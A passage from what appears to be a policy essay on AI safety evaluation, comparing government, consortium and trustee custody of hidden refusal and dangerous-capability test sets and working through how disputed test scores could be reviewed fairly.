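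A developer could have its staff or paid helpers join an open community that holds the data. Delayed publication would help others spot bad questions and dishonest reviewers, but only after the fact. That may be acceptable for tests of honesty or ordinary refusals, where the community can replace a leaked question, but no open community should read a test with dangerous answers.

### Dividing the powers

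Each of these bodies would be a bad choice for at least one of the powers that make up ownership, so the table shows three ways to divide those powers. Government custody suits tests with dangerous answers, and the consortium arrangement suits ordinary refusal tests. The third arrangement would help small makers if someone founded a trustee.

| Power | Government custody | Consortium custody | Trustee custody (proposed) |
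|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The government | The consortium | The test's maker |
| Custody | A national institute | Consortium staff, with no access for members | The trustee |
| Running the test | The institute | An outside evaluator, in an enclave | Any evaluator the trustee approves |
| Publishing results | The institute, by a legal deadline | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Correcting items | Outside experts with clearance | A panel with no ties to members | The maker, if an auditor agrees |
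| Releasing items | The institute, after a hazard review | The consortium, on a fixed schedule | The trustee, under the maker's written instructions |

Suppose a refusal test has 400 hidden prompts, and a model passes if it gives no more than 8 harmful replies. The evaluator counts 14. The developer disputes the score because its own tests found far fewer, but it hasn't seen the prompts or the replies.

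Suppose a reviewer rereads the 14 failed replies and decides that 6 are harmless, leaving 8, so the model passes. Rereading only the failures can never lower the score, so the reviewer should also reread a random sample of the 386 replies that the evaluator marked as safe. If 2 out of 100 turn out to be harmful, the count rises to 10 and the model fails. There are probably a few more harmful replies among the 286 that nobody has reread.

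Some disputes are about how the evaluator ran the model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor use both a standard set-up and the company's preferred one, and report both scores. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher score should usually settle the dispute, because someone trying to misuse the model will also look for the set-up that works best.

Under government custody, the cleared experts would do the rereading, so the institute would not be reviewing its own marking. If the review were unfinished by the legal deadline, the institute would publish the score and label it disputed, so the developer couldn't keep a bad result secret by prolonging the argument. A developer that suspected a political motive could cite the experts' published reasons, or the lack of them, in court.

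The developer's rivals in the consortium might be glad to see it fail. They might also want the panel to accept borderline replies, because their own models give similar ones. The panel should therefore have no ties to any member. If the panel changes a marking rule, the evaluator has to rescore every model in the round, including those that passed.

A trustee could let a second evaluator run the same prompts and mark the replies without seeing the first set of marks. If both evaluators failed the model, the developer would have little basis for disputing the result. If they disagreed, the maker and the auditor would read the replies that the evaluators had marked differently and decide whether the marking rule was at fault or one evaluator had misapplied it. The developer would have to put its model in the enclave again for the second run, so its agreement with the trustee should include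 that requirement before the first score is known.
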